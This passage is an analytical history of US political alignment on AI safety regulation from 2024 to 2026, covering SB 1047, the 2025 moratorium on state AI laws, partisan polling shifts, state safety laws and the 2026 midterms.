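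Cruz had linked safety with ethics in his speech, but the committee treated them separately when it voted. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the act, and their support made it easy for business-minded Republicans to back but also fit Cruz's theory of regulatory capture. The committee did not formally report the bill to the full Senate until December 18, and it never became law, so Biden's order remained the institute's main protection.

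### SB 1047 and the House task force

Biden's order mixed safety with ethics, so Republican opposition to it is weak evidence of how either party saw catastrophic risk alone. California's SB 1047 is a better test because it contained almost nothing on bias. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans to prevent disasters such as mass-casualty events, and let the state's attorney general sue those who did not.

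Musk supported the bill in August, about six weeks after endorsing Trump, although it could have applied to his own AI company. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former House speaker, opposed it. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

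The legislature's votes on SB 1047 looked more like ordinary party politics. The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9. Democrats held about three-quarters of the seats in each house, so most of the votes in favor must have come from them. A Democratic governor then vetoed the Democratic bill, which one of Trump's richest supporters had supported. Most of the companies it would have regulated are in California, which gave Democrats there a reason for caution that Democrats in other states did not have.

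A House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats published its report on AI in December 2024, the month after Trump won. Its members agreed on more than 80 recommendations, and broadly wanted existing agencies to handle AI within their own fields and Congress to act step by step. They could agree partly because the report did not propose licensing or a powerful new regulator. Members of both parties were still willing to sign the same document on AI after a campaign in which one party had called the other's policy dangerous, but that did not amount to bipartisan support for anything like SB 1047.

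### What voters thought

Politicians had begun to divide over AI regulation by mid-2024, but voters seem to have divided later. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes an automated survey that has asked 11 American adults a day, since April 18, 2024, how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." By May 31, 2026, it had 8,551 respondents. Republicans' average support rose above Democrats' in December 2024 and stayed higher. Democrats had been more supportive in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey.

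Although Republicans were more supportive of AI, average support among all respondents fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days of the survey to 0.46 in the last 30, on a scale from −3 to +3. Jones estimates that support rose until about April 2025 and then fell.

The survey is better evidence of when opinion changed than of what Americans as a whole think. Jones recruits from about 90,000 eligible users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, who are not a random sample of Americans. Fewer than 5% of the respondents were 65 or older. The survey gets eleven responses a day, or about 330 a month before they are divided by party, so the true crossing could have come somewhat earlier or later than December. The statement is also about AI development in general, and a person can agree with it while wanting strict safety rules.

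The Pew Research Center recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which makes it a better guide to levels of opinion. Pew has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, the share fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. It was therefore 13 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2023, but 1 point lower in 2025.

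Three-quarters of the Democratic increase happened by the end of 2023, under a Democratic president and before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump. ChatGPT's release is a more likely cause of that part than party politics.

Opinion of AI companies also became more partisan. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which rates the reputations of the most visible companies in the United States, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened.

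### Two explanations for the swing

National averages can hide a lot, as the answers to two Pew Research Center questions show. In 2024 and again in February 2026, Pew asked Americans how confident they were that the government would regulate AI effectively, and that companies would develop and use it responsibly. The figures below, from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), show the share with little or no confidence.

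| Little or no confidence in | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | 59% | 65% |
| Partisan gap | +16 points | −13 points | +1 point | −12 points |

On the government question, Republicans' distrust fell from 70% to 61%, while Democrats' rose from 54% to 74%. Republicans went from being 16 points more distrustful than Democrats to 13 points less, a swing of 29 points. Because the parties moved in opposite directions, much of the change canceled out nationally, and overall distrust rose by only 5 points.

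One explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. The reversal fits this explanation, since Biden was president during the first survey and Trump during the second. A comparison with Europe also supports it. Anderson and Bishop found that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats evidently still believed that a government could regulate AI, but doubted that Trump's would.

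Trust in government can't explain the companies question, where the gap swung by 13 points in the same direction, because companies like OpenAI aren't elected. Voters seem more likely to have been following party leaders. Trump and many of the AI industry's best-known figures had embraced each other, which gave Republicans a reason to think better of AI companies and Democrats a reason to think worse of them. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, is an exception. It angered the Trump administration in 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its reputation differed by only 1 point between the parties. One company is weak evidence, but if Republicans had simply come to like AI companies in general, Anthropic should have benefited too.

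Trump attacked Biden's order in December 2023 and the platform repeated the attack in July 2024, but in Jones's survey, Republicans' support for AI development overtook Democrats' only after the election. This timing is some evidence against the idea that Republican voters simply adopted their leaders' views. Jones suggests that people see more to gain from a powerful technology when their party is about to hold power. Most voters may also have been unaware of their leaders' views on AI until Musk and other technology executives became a visible part of Trump's circle.

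Both explanations are probably partly right. If the 13-point swing on companies roughly measures how far party feeling about the industry had moved, then trust in whoever is in office would account for about 16 of the 29 points on government. This estimate is crude, because following leaders could affect answers about government more than answers about companies. Trust that depends on who holds the White House should reverse when a Democrat next wins it, but opinions that voters have learned from their leaders could last much longer.

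## The 2025 fight over state AI laws

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and signed a replacement three days later. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gave White House officials 180 days to write an AI action plan and told them to look for anything agencies had done under Biden's order that might hold back American "AI dominance." It also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and mentioned safety only when citing the title of Biden's order.

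On February 11, Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He then complained about image generators that drew George Washington as black. Cruz had made both arguments a year earlier.

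On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security," but kept the institute's voluntary agreements with companies and its testing for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants AI safeguards, called this a continuation of the institute's core mission. The administration evidently objected more to the word "safety" than to testing for weapons risks.

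### Altman returns to the Senate

On May 8, 2025, Sam Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to require government approval of AI systems in advance. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman answered (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Two years earlier, he had asked senators to create a licensing agency. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI*, noted that senators barely challenged him on the change.

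When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether the industry could regulate itself, Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of rules going too far as he learned "how the world works." Schatz said he didn't think any Democrat on the committee was proposing European-style approval before release, and no one at the hearing clearly supported licensing anymore.

Cruz also cited the 1998 law that stopped states from imposing certain taxes on the internet. He described that moratorium as lasting ten years, though the original law set it at three. Within weeks of his remarks, House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

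### How the moratorium failed

Preemption is federal action that overrides state laws or bars states from making them. The 2025 moratorium was unusually broad because it would have blocked state AI laws when Congress had no national AI law to replace them. The House text would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", with similar language for AI systems and automated decisions.

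House Republicans put the moratorium in the "One Big Beautiful Bill," Trump's tax and spending package, which the House passed in May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill. She later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

A budget bill appealed to the ban's supporters because the Senate could pass it with a simple majority, without Democratic votes, but the Senate's Byrd Rule limits such bills to provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. To satisfy the rule, Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal grants. According to Insurance Journal (2025), states that regulated AI would lose access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Opponents warned that these states could also lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program (Axios, 2025). This gave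 governors a financial reason to fight the provision, regardless of their views on AI.

Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, organized a letter with 16 other Republican governors. They supported the wider bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance," but wanted the moratorium removed. *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*, from the Arkansas Governor's Office, quotes their warning that people would be at risk until rules "ensuring safety and fairness" took effect. Cruz had spent 2024 attacking fairness rules as a left-wing project. State legislators sent their own letter, signed by 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.

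The fight also split Trump's supporters. The tech right mostly wanted the moratorium, while the populist right, Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley who distrust large technology companies, wanted to defeat it. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty." In a version of the story on Cheddar, Davis said he also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Cruz, Lutnick and David Sacks, by then the White House's AI adviser.

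On June 29, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had been the moratorium's loudest critic in her party. The moratorium would have lasted five years and exempted laws on child safety and the unauthorized use of a person's likeness. But Axios (2025) reported that the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Advocacy groups feared that this condition would undo Tennessee's protections for children and musicians.

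Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office, according to Woolf, and by Monday night she had abandoned the deal. She said in a statement to MeriTalk that the wording could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed removing the moratorium entirely. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

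Even Cruz voted to remove the ban on state AI regulation. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it, although he opposed the wider bill. In remarks reported in Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, Cruz blamed the defeat on China, Gavin Newsom and left-wing groups that wanted "woke AI," among others, but did not mention the Republican governors.

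### What the opponents wanted

Opponents of the moratorium had at least five kinds of reasons, and many people held several of them:

- Child protection. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the moratorium would undo a law her legislature had just passed, and that "we don't beta-test on our kids." Parents whose children had died after online harms also lobbied senators, PBS reported.
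- States' rights. Greene called the moratorium a violation of them, and the governors asked Congress to let states serve as "laboratories of democracy."
- Jobs. Some Republican dissenters argued that the moratorium would endanger employment, according to The Markup (2025).
- Religion. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was "among the most blasphemous endeavors." A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May were milder. They wanted AI to keep advancing, but responsibly.
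- Catastrophic risk. The Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigned on the issue, lists existential threats as one of its two broad concerns. The other is immediate harm.

Public arguments against the moratorium were mostly about child protection and states' rights. In her statement on the vote, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, but not losing control of AI.

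The Senate vote is weak evidence of support for AI safety. The amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell only struck one section of the bill, so a senator could vote for it without endorsing any test, license or reporting rule. The margin is also misleading, because Cruz joined the winning side after his compromise had collapsed. Before that, every Democrat was opposed, so a handful of Republican senators had been enough to deny him a majority.

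Still, the alliance changed who spoke for AI safety. In 2022, the best-known attempt to elect someone from the AI safety world to Congress was a run in a Democratic primary. By 2025, the Alliance for Secure AI and two bipartisan groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network, were working alongside Bannon's audience. Some religious conservatives also objected to building superhuman AI at all, a position closer to MIRI's than anything Cantwell said.

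### Sacks, Anthropic and the super PACs

On August 26, technology companies and investors, including Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, according to Woolf. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. In November, one of the two new super PACs, Leading the Future, chose its first target, Alex Bores, a Democratic New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress.

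Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill on the safety of advanced AI. According to Weigel's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025), Leading the Future's spokesman portrayed him as a tool of effective altruism. Bores used the attack to present himself as the candidate the industry feared. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, announced his own House campaign in the same week as Bores, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. The two state legislators most associated with AI safety laws were now both running for the House as Democrats.

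At least one prominent AI safety bill had a conservative Republican as its lead sponsor. In late September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have required developers to submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing program and barred them from releasing those systems without complying. The tests would have covered loss of human control and use by adversaries as a weapon. The bill addressed AI safety much more directly than the moratorium vote had. In May, Marcus (2025) had written in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* that the administration was drowning Hawley out. Hawley had since helped to defeat the moratorium, but few of the other Republicans who opposed preemption joined him in supporting mandatory tests.

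In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of increasingly capable AI. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic had supported California's new safety bill and opposed the moratorium. It had also hired former Biden officials, which made it easier to portray as a Democratic company.

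Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. He stressed that the company agreed with much of the administration's AI policy and had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department. He said Anthropic preferred a national standard to a collection of state laws, and that the California law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That exemption addresses much of Sacks's complaint about start-ups. Anthropic may still have expected to benefit from rules that its competitors liked less, though that wouldn't mean its fears about AI were insincere.

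### State laws and a second attempt at preemption

The California law, SB 53, was Wiener's milder successor to SB 1047. Newsom signed it on September 29. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The state Senate gave final approval by 29 to 8. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so the vote was probably close to party-line.

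New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, with similar duties for large developers. The Senate voted 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members voted for it. One possible reason for the difference is that New York voted before Sacks and the super PACs had made state safety laws a prominent target. Another, as with SB 1047, is that most of the affected companies are in California.

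In November, Republican leaders in Congress tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump endorsed the idea, pushing it publicly in a way he had not before the July vote. Democrats organized against it, including through a November 26 letter from Representative Matsui's office (2025), and Greene again objected on states' rights grounds. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because Sacks, its main architect, represented large technology companies. In early December, congressional leaders left the provision out of the bill.

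Trump then acted without Congress, as Biden had in 2023. On December 11, he signed an executive order that, according to Sanders and Schneier's *As the US midterms approach, AI is going to emerge*, threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal funding. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order itself could not cancel those laws. That would take Congress or a judge. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal preemption law that would exempt state child-safety rules, a concession to the argument that had hurt the moratorium most. About a week later, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes to it.

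### Congress in 2026

Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news outlet NOTUS, made the best attempt to count where members of Congress stand on AI. She searched for their public statements and bills on the subject in 2026 and found enough to classify 256 members as generally positive, critical or mixed (though her totals by party add up to 255).

| Attitude to AI | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
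| Positive | Nearly 70% | Under 15% |
| Critical | Under 15% | Nearly 60% |

Mathur describes her method as "inherently subjective," and her results partly depend on how members wanted to appear. After she emailed every member to check her classifications, a dozen Democrats ended up in the mixed group instead of the critical one. Without those changes, nearly 70% of the 134 Democrats in the database would have been classified as critical, about 9 percentage points more. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive about AI. Republicans were evidently more comfortable with a pro-AI label than Democrats were with an anti-AI one.

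Her categories are also a poor measure of views on AI safety in particular. She counted a Democrat's concern about privacy as critical and a Republican's support for faster construction permits as positive. A senator could hold both of those views and also want dangerous models tested. But the database does show that elected officials had divided by party over AI in general, which was hard to see in 2023.

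Republicans outside Washington were less united. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, had signed the letter against the moratorium, and a Republican legislator there proposed requiring AI developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. In February 2026, the White House told the state's senators that it was "categorically opposed" to the proposal. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed his own AI rules in December 2025 and argued that an executive order could not override state law. In June 2026, 98 Republican state legislators joined 104 Democrats and an independent in opposing another federal preemption proposal, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, from Senator Mike Moore's office.

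There was still some bipartisan cooperation in Congress. Mathur describes a House bill from one Republican and one Democrat that would have set national safety guidelines while preempting state regulation of AI developers. Such a compromise can attract members of both parties, but it can also lose Democrats who dislike preemption and Republicans who dislike new rules.

By September, the argument had moved much closer to catastrophic risk. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that several cyber incidents had raised fears of developers losing control of their models, and that politicians in both parties were suggesting responses. Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Hawley was investigating existential risk, and that John Thune, by then the Senate's Republican leader, was working with Amy Klobuchar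 on a plan to make companies test for and report catastrophic risks. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan and a Trump ally, said that "we must slow down development."

Trump dismissed the warnings as the work of "negative forces." Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with them, wanted to ban superintelligence, while others asked for a select committee or federal safety reviews.

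### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans supported by AI super PACs also lost.

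The safety side also had money. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favors AI safeguards and was founded by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one. Gage (2026) estimates in *The AI Factions* that super PACs focused on AI safety or populist opposition to AI spent $44.4 million, while those of the tech right spent $27.9 million. Leading the Future and Public First each used separate committees to support candidates in both parties, so neither side was treating AI as a single party's issue.

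It is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of electricity bills and water use. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and those results are much easier to interpret because the measures dealt only with data centers. Many of the industry's losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats won widely, and they would probably have struggled even without its support. Transformer's post-election analysis concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.
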